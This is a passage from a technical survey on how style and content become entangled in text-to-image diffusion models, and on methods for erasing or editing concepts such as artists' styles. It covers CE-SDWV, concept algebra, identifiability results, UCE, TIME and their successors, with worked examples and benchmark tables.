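### Co-occurrence in the training data

In "a photo of a bed", only the word "bed" could have led the model to add a pillow. The model must have learned this association, either in the text encoder or in the denoising network, and the obvious explanation is that beds in captioned photographs usually have pillows. Koh and colleagues do not count how often beds appear with pillows, so for this pair the explanation is an inference.

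Their experiments with DreamBooth come closer to a direct test. DreamBooth fine-tunes a model on a few photographs of one subject so that a special token represents it. After training on photographs of a bowl containing berries, the model kept putting berries in the bowl. The disentanglement ratio for keys was 0.44 for this bowl and berries, compared with 0.61 for the ordinary word "bowl". Apparently, a few pictures in which two things always appear together are enough for the model to link them.

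Fine-tuning also weakens the model's general representation of berries, so the ordinary delta vector works less precisely here. Koh and colleagues can instead learn $\delta$ in about 30 seconds from a photograph and a mask marking the unwanted region. In a comparison, 73.2% of participants preferred the learned vector to the ordinary one. The learned vector is unsuitable for most styles because it requires a mask of a specific region, and brushwork covers the whole canvas.

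*Image Generation from Contextually-Contradictory Prompts* (2025) gives further evidence, from attention maps, that words carry associations with things the prompt never mentions. It also finds that models often fail on prompts that contradict correlations in their training data. Because of such associations, erasing a concept can unintentionally remove other content. In *HOSE* (2026), suppressing "tench", a freshwater fish, also suppressed watery backgrounds and repetitive textures.

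### Meaning that spreads between tokens

The text encoder adds a second kind of entanglement, between words that are both in the prompt. As *A Cat Is A Cat (Not A Dog!)* describes, CLIP's encoder applies a causal mask $M$ when its tokens attend to one another:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top + M}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V, \qquad M_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & j \le i \\ -\infty & j > i \end{cases}$$

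An entry of $-\infty$ gives a later token a weight of zero, so "flower" contains nothing about the painter, while "gogh" can contain information about the flower. The end markers come last, so they can contain information about both.

Yu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tested this by blanking out embeddings after encoding. Blanking any single embedding except the start marker's left the image's overall content intact. When they combined the word embeddings from one prompt with the end markers from another, the image kept the first prompt's content but took on the second's style. If this holds generally, an editor who changes only the embedding for "gogh" would leave much of Van Gogh's style untouched. But their evidence is a set of example images, and they describe the end markers as carrying less information than the words.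 *DOS* (2025), a method for drawing several objects in one image, adjusts the end marker's embedding as well as those of the nouns.

In *CE-SDWV*, Tu, Feng and colleagues (2025) show more directly that other tokens' embeddings can carry a word's meaning. Adding "naked" to a prompt changed the attention maps of "smile" and of the end markers. When they removed the embedding of "naked" but kept the other altered embeddings, Stable Diffusion still produced sexual content. Deleting the word before encoding would have prevented this, but a filter that edits embeddings after encoding has to find every embedding that carries the word's meaning.

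Kaplan and colleagues found such transfer in only about 11% of item pairs, but it can give a word the wrong meaning. For "a standing zebra to the right of a city bus station", FLUX drew a zebra crossing. They collected 110 prompts that the model had misinterpreted in this way, and in 93% of them the word's embedding already had the wrong meaning when it left the encoder. Replacing that embedding with one from the same phrase encoded alone reduced these errors from 79% to 20% in one version of FLUX. FLUX's main encoder, T5, has no causal mask and passes information both ways, so the mask determines the direction of the mixing but is not its only cause.

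The same replacement could distinguish the two sources of entanglement. It corrects the zebra because the wrong meaning came from "bus station". It should have almost no effect on the bed, because "bed" brings in the pillow even when encoded alone.

### Suppressing a concept in every token

Because of this mixing, CE-SDWV, first posted in January 2025, edits every token in the prompt. It first builds a vocabulary for the target concept. For nudity, the language model GPT-4 supplied related words and sentences containing them. For styles and objects, Tu and colleagues filled in the template "an image of {object} in {artistic style} style", varying the object when the target was a style and the style when the target was an object. They encoded the sentences and stacked the embeddings of the target words and end markers into a matrix, with about 1,500 rows for an object. They then used singular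 value decomposition to find the matrix's strongest directions, and kept ten for an object and five for nudity.

For each token in a user's prompt, the method adds the token's embedding to the matrix as an extra row, repeats the decomposition, sets the strongest directions to zero and reads back the modified row. The extra row shifts those directions very little, by an average of 0.0056° in a test with nudity, so the result is close to the original embedding minus its orthogonal projection onto them. The directions come entirely from text, and a later section compares them with directions taken from activations.

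The edited embeddings produce poorer detail, so in the later denoising steps the method adjusts them to bring the predicted noise closer to the original model's. That alone would also bring the target back, so Tu and colleagues remove the part of each adjustment that lies in the target's subspace. In the nudity test, adjusting without this removal raised the number of detected body parts from 78 to 134. With it, the number rose only to 84, and FID against ordinary photographs improved from 16.89 to 13.66.

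They tested styles and objects on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with its own fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and classifiers that recognise each style and object. In the table, "removed" is the share of images generated from prompts for the target that the classifier no longer recognises as the target. The other columns give the classifiers' accuracy on retained concepts. ESD and SalUn, included for comparison, retrain parts of the model.

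| | Style removed | Other styles kept | Objects kept | Object removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 98.6% | 81.0% | 94.0% | 92.2% | 55.8% | 44.2% |
| SalUn | 86.3% | 90.4% | 95.1% | 86.9% | 96.4% | 99.6% |
| SEOT | 56.9% | 94.7% | 84.3% | 23.3% | 95.6% | 82.7% |
| CE-SDWV | 96.0% | 98.6% | 98.2% | 90.9% | 99.0% | 99.4% |

The gap between SEOT and CE-SDWV fits the idea that meaning spreads beyond the target word and the end markers, the only parts SEOT edits. But CE-SDWV also has a much larger vocabulary and the extra adjustment step, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that spread.

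The object comes before the style in the template, so the causal mask lets the style's embedding include information about the object, but not the reverse. Erasing a style could therefore have damaged objects, but the classifier still recognised them in 98.2% of images. Varying the object in the template probably helped, because it made the style the main thing the collected embeddings had in common.

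However, UnlearnCanvas pairs each of its styles with the same 20 objects, so no style is associated with particular subjects. The benchmark tests how well a method handles mixing in the encoder, but it largely excludes the co-occurrence that links Kirchner's name to women.

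## Editing style in the model's noise predictions: concept algebra

CE-SDWV has to edit every token in a prompt because a word's meaning spreads from one embedding to others. An editor can avoid this problem by working on the denoising network's noise predictions, which combine the influence of all the tokens in one vector. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2023) introduced such an edit in *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models*, along with a theory of why style should occupy a subspace. The idea that concepts are directions is older. In word embeddings, for example, "king" minus "queen" is roughly "man" minus "woman". Their paper added conditions under which a text-to-image model must have this structure.

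### The score, and why predicted noise can replace it

A caption leaves much of a picture open, so Wang and colleagues treat a prompt as assigning probabilities to concepts and images. "A nurse" makes a hospital background likely, and "a person" leaves the person's sex undecided. The score of a prompt $x$ at an image $z$ is the gradient of the log-probability:

$$s(z \mid x) = \nabla_z \log p(z \mid x)$$

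It points in the direction in which a small change to the image would most increase its probability under the prompt.

Stable Diffusion never computes this probability, but its noise prediction supplies the score. A noisy latent is $z_t = \alpha_t z_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$, where $z_0$ is the clean latent and $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set the amounts of picture and noise. For a single known $z_0$, the distribution of $z_t$ is Gaussian and its score is $-\epsilon/\sigma_t$. Averaging over all the clean latents that could have led to $z_t$ gives

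$$s_t(z_t \mid x) = -\frac{1}{\sigma_t}\,\mathbb{E}[\epsilon \mid z_t, x] \approx -\frac{1}{\sigma_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, x)$$

because a network trained on squared error learns to predict the average noise. At any one step, $\sigma_t$ is the same for every prompt, so an editor can subtract and project noise predictions exactly as if they were scores.

### The edit, step by step

Suppose that a user has a prompt for a portrait of a mathematician and wants the portrait in the style of Fauvism. The method works as follows:

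1. Write prompts $x_0, \dots, x_k$ that vary the style and hold the subject fixed, such as "a portrait of a mathematician in Art Deco style" and the same prompt with "Impressionist".
2. Run the network on the current noisy latent with each prompt. Subtract the prediction for $x_0$, the baseline, from each of the others, so that the subject cancels.
3. Take the span of these differences as the style subspace. In practice, Wang and colleagues use singular value decomposition and keep only the strongest directions, enough to explain a chosen share of the variation. With these directions as the columns of $Q$, the projection is $P = QQ^\top$.
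4. Replace only the component that lies in this subspace:

$$s_{\text{edit}} = (I - P)\,s_{\text{original}} + P\,s_{\text{new}}$$

5. Apply guidance, remove some noise, and return to step 2, because the subspace changes with the latent.

In an invented example, each prediction has three numbers. If the network predicts $(1, 2, 0)$ for Art Deco and $(1, 2, 3)$ for Impressionism, the difference is $(0, 0, 3)$ and the style subspace is the third axis. If the original prompt gives $(4, 1, 0)$ and the bare prompt "Fauvism style" gives $(0, 5, 2)$, the edited prediction is $(4, 1, 2)$. The edit leaves out the 5, which might represent a subject that Fauvists often painted. Concept composition, an earlier method, adds the whole difference between the style prompt's prediction and the empty prompt's. If the empty prompt gives zeros, the result is $(4, 6, 2)$, which includes the unwanted subject as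 well as the style.

For the mathematician, Wang and colleagues used 28 styles suggested by ChatGPT, from Byzantine to Street Art. Each denoising step therefore needs about 30 noise predictions, compared with two in ordinary generation, and they acknowledge that this is burdensome. They used the original prompt alone for the first 20% of the steps to help preserve the content.

### How many directions style needs

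The method would be impractical if style needed thousands of example prompts. Wang and colleagues proved that a concept with $L$ possible values needs at most $L - 1$ directions. Let $p_l$ be the distribution of images for the $l$-th value, with the subject held fixed, and $s_l$ its score. A prompt that assigns probability $q_l$ to each value has the score

$$\nabla \log \sum_l q_l\,p_l = \sum_l \pi_l\,s_l, \qquad \pi_l = \frac{q_l\,p_l}{\sum_j q_j\,p_j}$$

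The weights $\pi_l$ add up to one, so subtracting $s_0$ leaves $\sum_{l \ge 1} \pi_l (s_l - s_0)$, which is a combination of only $L - 1$ differences.

If sex is treated as having two values, it can be represented by one direction, which is found from the prompts "a man" and "a woman". Stable Diffusion almost always generated men for "a portrait of a mathematician". When Wang and colleagues replaced the noise prediction's component along this direction with the component for "a person", the model generated both men and women. Setting the component halfway between those for "a male nurse" and "a female nurse" produced androgynous figures, although no single prompt had described them.

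Style has far more than two values, but it may be a combination of simpler concepts such as colour, stroke and texture. If these have $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_3$ values, the bound on the number of directions becomes $(L_1 - 1) + (L_2 - 1) + (L_3 - 1)$. Five palettes, four kinds of stroke and three textures make 60 styles, which would need up to 59 directions if treated as unrelated but at most $4 + 3 + 2 = 9$ under this bound. This reduction depends on each component producing its own visible features, whatever the values of the others. A texture that looks different under thick strokes than under thin ones would violate this condition.

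### Causal separability

Both bounds assume causal separability, which means that the visual features of one concept can be generated without knowing the value of the other. Formally, an image $y$ must equal $g(y_a, y_b, \xi)$, where $y_a$ contains the features due to style $a$, $y_b$ those due to content $b$, and $\xi$ everything else. The function $g$ must be differentiable and invertible, and the three parts must be independent given $a$ and $b$.

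The proof that scores then add takes only a few lines. By the rule for changing variables,

$$p(y \mid a, b) = p(y_a \mid a)\;p(y_b \mid b)\;p(\xi)\;|\det J|$$

where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the inverse of $g$. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients:

$$s(y \mid a, b) = s_a(y) + s_b(y) + s_0(y)$$

The last term is the same for every prompt. If two prompts share a subject, subtracting their scores also cancels $s_b$ and leaves a difference that depends only on style. Style directions found using prompts about mathematicians should therefore also work for prompts about power plants.

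The edit needs slightly more than this. The proof shows that scores add, but not that the style and content subspaces are at right angles. Substituting the sum into the formula for the edit, and assuming that $P$ covers the whole style subspace, gives

$$s_{\text{edit}} = s_a^{\text{new}} + s_b^{\text{original}} + s_0 + P\,(s_b^{\text{new}} - s_b^{\text{original}})$$

The last term is an error. It vanishes if the two subspaces are perpendicular, or if the new prompt names the same subject as the original. In the second case, the result is the score of the new prompt, so in a model that fitted the theory perfectly, concept algebra would do no better than asking for "a portrait of a mathematician in Fauvism style" directly. It can help only where the model handles the combined prompt badly.

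### Deer, nurses and Cubism

Sex and species are not causally separable. A male deer usually has antlers and a man does not, so no set of visual features represents "male" regardless of species. Wang and colleagues took a direction for sex from "a buck on the grass" and "a doe on the grass", and used it to replace the corresponding component of "a portrait of a nurse" with that of "a man", but the nurse did not become male. The evidence is one set of example images, but it fits the theory, since a direction taken from men and women had changed the sex of people in other portraits. The prompts that define a subspace should therefore use subjects similar to the one in the image.

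Cubism was among the 28 styles, and it changes shapes as well as colours and strokes. Causal separability can still hold, because $g$ can be nonlinear. If Cubism broke every subject into flat planes by the same rule, $y_a$ could describe the rule, $y_b$ the subject's ordinary shape, and $g$ could combine them. The condition fails if the rule depends on the subject. For example, a Cubist portrait may show a nose in profile on a face seen from the front, and a bottle has no equivalent. The condition also fails if the picture becomes so abstract that one can no longer recover the subject, because $g$ would not be invertible. Cubism probably violates the condition to some degree, and more for some subjects than for others. Roerich's mountain-like trees raise the same difficulty. Wang and colleagues did not report results for each style or include Cubism in their main test.

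### The test on unlikely pairs

That test combined seven styles with seven subjects that rarely appear in them. The styles were Baroque painting, traditional Chinese painting, Pop art, Gothic stained glass, Pre-Raphaelite painting, Victorian botanical illustration and Japanese Edo-period art. The subjects included a nuclear power plant, a jazz concert and an artificial intelligence lab. For each of the 49 pairs, ten raters saw one reference image for the style and one for the content, along with three methods' outputs in random order. They ranked the outputs by how well each matched both references, or marked them all as bad.

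| | Share of judgements | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Concept algebra preferred | 0.476 | 0.023 |
| Concept composition preferred | 0.164 | 0.017 |
| Direct prompting preferred | 0.162 | 0.017 |
| All bad | 0.198 | 0.018 |

Concept algebra won nearly three times as often as either rival, though in slightly under half of all judgements. The standard errors match what 490 independent judgements would give, but these were not independent because ten people rated the same 49 sets of images. The true uncertainty is therefore probably larger, but the gap is wide enough that concept algebra's lead would still be clear.

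The cause of the gap is less clear. Concept algebra again used the original prompt alone for the first 20% of the steps, when much of the layout takes shape, and Wang and colleagues don't describe doing this for the other two methods. Some of its advantage in preserving content could come from this schedule rather than the projection. Running direct prompting on the same schedule would have separated the two effects.

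A smaller comparison better isolates the effect of the projection. Using "male" as a negative prompt for "a portrait of a king" did not make the king less male, but limiting the same subtraction to the subspace for sex did in the examples shown.

Wang and colleagues also tried to undo an association learned in fine-tuning. After DreamBooth training on photographs of a toy, the model drew carpet around the toy even when the prompt placed it in front of the Eiffel Tower, much as Koh and colleagues' model kept putting berries in the bowl. Wang and colleagues compared the predictions for "a toy" and "a soccer ball", then used the fine-tuned model only where the two differed and the original model everywhere else. This works because the toy and the carpet occupy different parts of the picture. The method could not separate Kirchner's line from his figures, because they occupy the same parts.

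### Later tests on food and on SDXL

In *Understanding the Limitations of Diffusion Concept Algebra Through Food*, Zeng, Chen and Wong (2024) applied the method to dishes, treating the cuisine as the "style" and the ingredient as the content. They projected the predictions for many prompts onto the cuisine subspace and used the silhouette score to measure how well prompts for the same cuisine clustered together. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is higher for tighter, more distinct clusters. They then adjusted for each ingredient's mean and variance and recalculated the score. A large improvement means that the ingredient had been shifting points within a subspace meant for cuisine alone.

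| Prompts | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| "[ingredient] in [region] cuisine" | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| "food in [region] cuisine made with [ingredient]" | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Foods with strong regional ties (bread into Japanese cuisine) | −0.17 | 0.54 |
| Cooking techniques (raw chicken) | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Rewording the prompts removed most of the ingredient's influence, even though both versions describe the same dishes. The text encoder's causal mask may be part of the reason, since the region comes after the ingredient only in the first wording, but Zeng and colleagues do not test this explanation. How separable the concepts are depends on the wording of the prompts as well as on the concepts.

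The edits worked worst on food with strong regional ties. Changing bread to Japanese cuisine style produced sushi with a bread-like texture on top, and a sandwich became a plate for sushi. Other edits changed only the food's surroundings. Asian cuisine added chopsticks and small dishes of rice, much as Kirchner's name added women. The method keeps any direction that separates the example prompts, so if chopsticks appear whenever the cuisine is Asian, they become part of the "style". Varying the prompts' subject does not help if the model adds the same extra content to every subject. DICE, described in a later section, instead looks for a style subspace in contrasting images.

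In *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models*, Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues (2025) proved that adding score differences combines concepts correctly when each concept controls its own independent set of features and leaves the others as they are in the baseline. The features may be abstract and need not be known. However, the proof guarantees only that the combined distribution of clean images is correct. Generating from it by ordinary diffusion requires the same structure to hold for noisy images, which they could guarantee only when an orthogonal transformation, such as a rotation, links the images to the features. Concept algebra has the same weakness, since Wang and colleagues have to assume causal separability at every noise level.

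Bradley and colleagues could compose yellow objects with blue, cyan and magenta ones, but not with red or green ones, although the clean-image theory covers all of these pairs. With SDXL, they could add a red hat to a dog but could not combine "photo of a dog" with "photo of a horse". They report that style and content combine consistently well in practice, and give the example of a particular dog painted in the manner of Van Gogh. Wang and colleagues' raters were much less impressed by composition, but the subjects in that study had been chosen to be unlikely in the styles they were paired with. Composition may work well mainly for pairs that the model could already handle.

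*Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (Bradley, 2025) tested whether style and subject have perpendicular directions in SDXL, using 24 prompts naming animals, art styles, foods or accessories. For each prompt, the direction was the average change in the network's activations relative to an empty prompt. Directions within a category had cosines of 0.41 to 0.47, compared with 0.27 to 0.33 for directions from different categories. The categories are therefore partly separate but not perpendicular. Some of the overlap between categories may come from the baseline, because all prompts differ from an empty one in some common way.

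Bradley also divided the average cosine within categories by the average between them. This ratio was 1.4 to 1.6 for the activations but only 1.31 in the latent space, where concept algebra operates. The separation was strongest near the U-Net's innermost layers. Wang and colleagues had already suggested editing there to save computation, and Zeng and colleagues suggested it because edits to the output seemed to change texture more than meaning.

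### What data can and cannot settle

In concept algebra, someone must decide which prompts share a subject and differ in style. Research on identifiability, or whether data can ever determine the factors behind it, explains why some help of this kind is necessary.

Suppose that two independent standard normal variables produce every picture, $u$ for content and $v$ for style. Define

$$u' = \frac{u + v}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v' = \frac{u - v}{\sqrt{2}}$$

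These are also independent standard normal variables, and a renderer that first undoes the mixing would produce the same pictures from them. But changing $u'$ changes both content and style. We could not tell which pair is the right one from any number of unlabelled pictures.

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved more generally that, for any two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many one-to-one mappings leave the distribution unchanged while making every new factor depend on every old one. They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven data sets. The random seed and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and without labels they could not tell which models had separated the factors well. The theorem does not rule out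 success when the data or the model has helpful structure. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) likewise says that some models may naturally settle on the right factors for real data.

Text-to-image models have labels, because captions often name the subject and the style. Captions help most when subjects and styles appear in varied combinations, which is why Kirchner's name is a hard case.

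Pairs of pictures provide stronger information. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) defines content as whatever stays the same between two versions of a picture, and style as whatever may change. It proves that a network trained to give both versions the same representation, while keeping that representation as varied as possible, recovers all of the content and nothing else, up to an invertible relabelling. The proof allows style to depend on content, but every style variable must have some chance of changing, and nearly every combination of content and style must be possible, which would not hold for a painter who only painted women.

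The theorem does not recover the style, and a representation that contains the content and "nothing else" can still predict style well when the style depends on the content. In simulations by von Kügelgen and colleagues, the learned representation explained 99 to 100% of the variation in content, after rounding, in three of four settings and 98% in the other. It also explained 80% of the variation in style when the style depended on the content, compared with 7% in the simplest setting.

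Creating suitable pairs is also difficult. In rendered scenes with seven kinds of object, changing the hues before rendering let the network identify the object every time. Distorting the colours of the finished pictures was meant to have a similar effect, but the network then identified the object only 42% of the time. The prompts in concept algebra serve as such pairs, and they have the same problem when changing the style word also changes the subject.

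Without pairs, one can compare whole collections, such as the works of several painters. Shrestha and Fu (2024) proved in *Content-Style Learning from Unaligned Domains* that two collections can be enough to recover both content and style if content and style are independent and the collections' styles differ sufficiently. Earlier results for nonlinear models required at least $2d + 1$ collections for $d$ style variables and independence between all the individual variables.

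In *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence*, Timilsina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) replaced the assumption that content and style are independent with a requirement that small changes in content and small changes in style move the picture in perpendicular directions. This allows style to depend on content. If the directions are not quite perpendicular, their method still recovers the content, but the learned style may keep traces of it. The limit on these traces shrinks to zero as the angle approaches 90 degrees. Bradley's cosines make exact right angles in SDXL seem unlikely, although they measure activations rather than changes in pictures.

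Both results for unpaired collections assume that every collection has the same distribution of content. Comparing Roerich's mountains with Kirchner's women would violate that assumption. A method that matched their content anyway would have to treat the mountains and the women as style.

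## Rewriting the cross-attention weights: Unified Concept Editing and its successors

Concept algebra has to run again for every image, and anyone with a copy of the model can skip it. Editing the weights avoids both problems. The best-known edit of this kind is UCE, which Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*. It computes new key and value matrices, $W_K$ and $W_V$, with one formula and no training. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) still uses UCE as a baseline, but warns that such edits vary in how well they isolate a target without harming unrelated features.

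### TIME, the forerunner

UCE builds on TIME, which Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023) introduced in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. TIME changes a model's defaults for details that a prompt doesn't specify. To make roses blue by default, a user supplies the prompts "a pack of roses" and "a pack of blue roses". TIME pairs each token of the first prompt with the same token in the second. The second "roses" comes after "blue", so its embedding contains information about the colour, and TIME can ignore the token "blue".

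Let $c_i$ be the embedding of a token in the first prompt and $c_i^*$ that of its partner. For each of the two matrices, TIME finds the $W$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \|W c_i - W_{\text{old}}\,c_i^*\|^2 + \lambda\,\|W - W_{\text{old}}\|_F^2$$

where the last term adds up the squared changes to all the entries of the matrix. The first term makes plain "roses" produce the keys and values of blue roses. The second keeps the new matrix close to the old one in every direction equally, whether or not a direction matters to other flowers.

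This uniform penalty gave neighbouring concepts limited protection. Orgad and colleagues tested 104 edits, each with five neighbouring prompts whose images should not have changed. After an edit that turned dogs green, for example, cats and foxes should have kept their usual colours. CLIP matched 90.1% of the images for these neighbouring prompts to the unedited description before editing, but only 68.3% afterwards. FID against ordinary photographs improved slightly, from 12.67 to 12.10, so it did not reflect this damage.

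### The objective and its solution

UCE adds a list of concepts to keep. An editor chooses a set $E$ of targets, a substitute $c_i^*$ for each target, and a set $P$ of retained concepts. For an artist's name, the substitute can be simply "art". UCE then minimises

$$\sum_{i \in E} \|W c_i - W_{\text{old}}\,c_i^*\|^2 + \sum_{j \in P} \|W c_j - W_{\text{old}}\,c_j\|^2$$

The first sum sends each target to the output of its substitute, and the second asks each retained concept to produce the same output as before. Because the expression is quadratic in $W$, its minimum is where the derivative equals zero:

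$$\sum_{i \in E} (W c_i - W_{\text{old}}\,c_i^*)\,c_i^\top + \sum_{j \in P} (W c_j - W_{\text{old}}\,c_j)\,c_j^\top = 0$$

Collecting the terms that contain $W$ on one side and multiplying by an inverse gives the solution:

$$W = W_{\text{old}} \left(\sum_{i \in E} c_i^* c_i^\top + \sum_{j \in P} c_j c_j^\top\right)\left(\sum_{i \in E} c_i c_i^\top + \sum_{j \in P} c_j c_j^\top\right)^{-1}$$

The inverse exists only if the listed embeddings span the whole embedding space, which has 768 dimensions in Stable Diffusion 1.4, so a short list is not enough. Novello and Tonello therefore write UCE with TIME's penalty included, which adds $\lambda I$ inside both brackets and guarantees that the inverse exists.

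When a concept has several tokens, UCE edits only the last one. This works for "Van Gogh", but Zhang and colleagues, whose work on double projections appears below, found that it fails for "golf ball". Replacing "ball" with "sphere" leaves "golf sphere", which the model still tends to draw as a golf ball.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose that $W_{\text{old}}$ is the identity matrix, so that each embedding is also its own value vector. Let the target, Van Gogh, be $(0.6, 0.8)$, and let "art", at $(1, 0)$, be both the substitute and the only retained concept. The formula gives

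$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1.6 & 0.8 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The new matrix sends Van Gogh to $(1, 0)$ and leaves "art" at $(1, 0)$. Both constraints hold exactly, so the loss is zero. But an unlisted concept at $(0, 1)$, perhaps another painter, becomes $(0.5, 0)$. It is now half as long and points in the same direction as "art".

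The unlisted vector equals 1.25 times the target minus 0.75 times the retained concept. Because the map is linear, the vector's output must be the same combination of their outputs, $1.25\,(1,0) - 0.75\,(1,0)$. A later section covers this limit for linear edits in general.

For a single target $c$, Zhang and colleagues write the change in the weights as

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{old}}(c^* - c)\;c^\top N^{-1}$$

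where $N$ is the matrix that UCE inverts. Every embedding $x$ therefore moves in the same direction as the target, by a distance proportional to $c^\top N^{-1} x$. In the example, this multiple is 1 for the target, 0 for the retained concept and 1.25 for the unlisted one, so the concept nobody mentioned moves further than the one the editor wanted to erase.

Adding the penalty weakens the edit. With $\lambda = 1$, the unlisted concept moves to about $(0.18, 0.65)$, much closer to its original position. But the target reaches only $(0.78, 0.44)$, and the retained concept shifts to $(1.07, -0.13)$.

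Gandikota and colleagues' largest experiment shows what can happen to unlisted concepts in a real model. From a set of 1,000 artists, they erased some and listed the rest as concepts to retain. They then generated images from COCO captions, which describe everyday scenes that were on neither list.

| Artists erased | CLIP score on ordinary captions | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.32 | 14.49 |
| 50 | 31.22 | 15.10 |
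| 100 | 30.08 | 15.09 |
| 500 | 21.06 | 72.40 |
| 1,000 | 16.79 | 85.48 |

The two-dimensional example suggests a reason for the collapse. A thousand artists' names can span most or all of the 768 embedding dimensions, so the embedding of an ordinary word is probably close to some mixture of the artists' embeddings. As the edit maps more artists to "art", it also maps more of the ordinary word's embedding to "art".

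The same reasoning explains a more encouraging result. Gandikota and colleagues report that listing some artists also reduced the damage to artists who were on neither list. If a painter's embedding lies mostly within the span of the retained ones, that painter is protected along with them. (The section on CASE covers UCE's scores on the Holistic Unlearning Benchmark.)

### Choosing the substitute

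The substitute affects $\Delta W$ only through the factor $c^* - c$. For a single target, a substitute closer to the target therefore moves every other concept proportionally less. If the substitute in the example were $(0.8, 0.6)$ instead of $(1, 0)$, the unlisted concept would end at $(0.25, 0.75)$ instead of $(0.5, 0)$. But the new substitute has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with Van Gogh, so prompts for Van Gogh would still produce very similar images.

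There may be no correct choice of replacement concept. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) calls the choice inherently subjective, since an editor could replace "Barack Obama" with "person" or with something more specific.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, a different team from the one behind double projections, measured the effect of this choice in *SELECT*, first posted in October 2025. They erased ten targets, including a cat, Pikachu and the Eiffel Tower, and varied only the kind of substitute. They used SPEED, a closed-form method related to UCE. The table shows the percentage drop in the edited model's response to each group of concepts.

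| Kind of substitute | Examples for "cat" | Target | Neighbouring concepts | Random concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlaps with the target | kitten, house cat | 4.2 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Looks similar | tiger, lynx | 10.1 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Generic or empty | animal, empty prompt | 12.9 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| Sibling | wolf, rabbit | 15.5 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Unrelated | chair, airplane | 25.3 | 4.5 | 0.4 |

This is roughly what the algebra predicts. Distant substitutes erased more and did more damage, nearly all of it to neighbouring concepts. Siblings, which belong to the same category as the target but lack its defining features, suppressed the target more than generic substitutes did and did slightly less damage. They did the least damage to neighbours relative to how much they erased, at 0.15 points per point of suppression. Unrelated substitutes were second at 0.18, so most of their extra damage comes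 with their stronger erasure.

Erasing an artist's style depends more on the choice of substitute than erasing a celebrity's face does. In a test with seven kinds of substitute, 35% of the substitutes failed to weaken a style by the required amount, compared with 3% for celebrities. The researchers also transplanted one edited cross-attention layer at a time into the original model. On average, a single layer reproduced 72% of the erasure effect for celebrities but only 24% for styles.

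*SELECT* also describes how to choose siblings automatically. A language model proposes candidates, and the method discards those that share too many associations with the target. It then picks the one that fits most naturally into the target's prompts. For Van Gogh's style, the language model's instructions suggest photorealism or De Stijl.

On 100 erased and 100 retained styles, the results were mixed. With SPEED, replacing "art" with a chosen style lowered the CLIP score from 26.93 to 25.70 for erased styles, but also from 28.63 to 27.80 for retained styles. With MACE, which trains a small add-on for each concept, the score fell from 22.47 to 21.82 for erased styles and from 28.20 to 28.06 for retained styles. The retained styles were all on the list of concepts to keep, so these figures don't measure damage to the styles of unlisted painters.

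A fair test of that would exclude some of the target's neighbouring concepts from the edit and use them only to measure damage. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* does this with concepts such as "Will Smith" when the target is "Barack Obama". The three methods below, all from 2026, change what UCE constrains, but none clearly includes such a test in its main style results.

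### Double projections: no change to the listed concepts

In UCE, retention is one term in a sum, so an edit can slightly damage a retained concept if that improves erasure. Zhang and colleagues make retention a strict condition by requiring $\Delta W c_j = 0$ for every retained concept.

Their first projection produces the substitute, $c^*$. The editor lists several safe concepts, and the method takes the point in their span closest to the target, $c$, which makes $c^* - c$ as short as possible. If the editor lists only one safe concept, the method uses it unchanged, as UCE does.

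The second projection removes from the target everything that lies in the span of the retained concepts. If $r$ is the remainder, the update for one target is

$$\Delta W = \frac{W_{\text{old}}(c^* - c)\,r^\top}{\|r\|^2}$$

Retained concepts are orthogonal to $r$, so the edit does not move them, while it maps the target exactly to its substitute. In the two-dimensional example, $r$ is $(0, 0.8)$ and the resulting matrix is the same as UCE's, with the same damage to $(0, 1)$. The two methods differ when UCE includes its penalty or when the constraints conflict. In those cases UCE compromises, while double projections give priority to the retained concepts.

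The guarantee covers only the span of the listed concepts. An unlisted embedding $y$ moves $(r \cdot y)/\|r\|^2$ times as far as the target. This multiple can be large when the retained concepts closely resemble the target, because $r is then short. Protecting a concept close to the target can therefore increase the damage to unlisted concepts. If the retained concept in the example were $(0.8, 0.6)$ instead of $(1, 0)$, the concept at $(0, 1)$ would move 2.86 times as far as the target.

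To test styles, Zhang and colleagues erased Warhol, Caravaggio, Picasso, Rembrandt and Van Gogh from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time. On average, CLIP recognised the target artist in 79.5% of the original images, 14.5% after UCE and 11.7% after double projections. UCE lowered accuracy on the other artists by only 1.1 points, so double projections, which lowered it by 0.5, had little room to improve.

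The erasure figures may also overstate how well both methods work. CLIP assigned each image one label from a list, and the list for Van Gogh included "Starry Night scene", "sunflower painting" and "cypress trees". An image that still looked like a Van Gogh could match one of these labels better than his name, and would then apparently count as a successful erasure.

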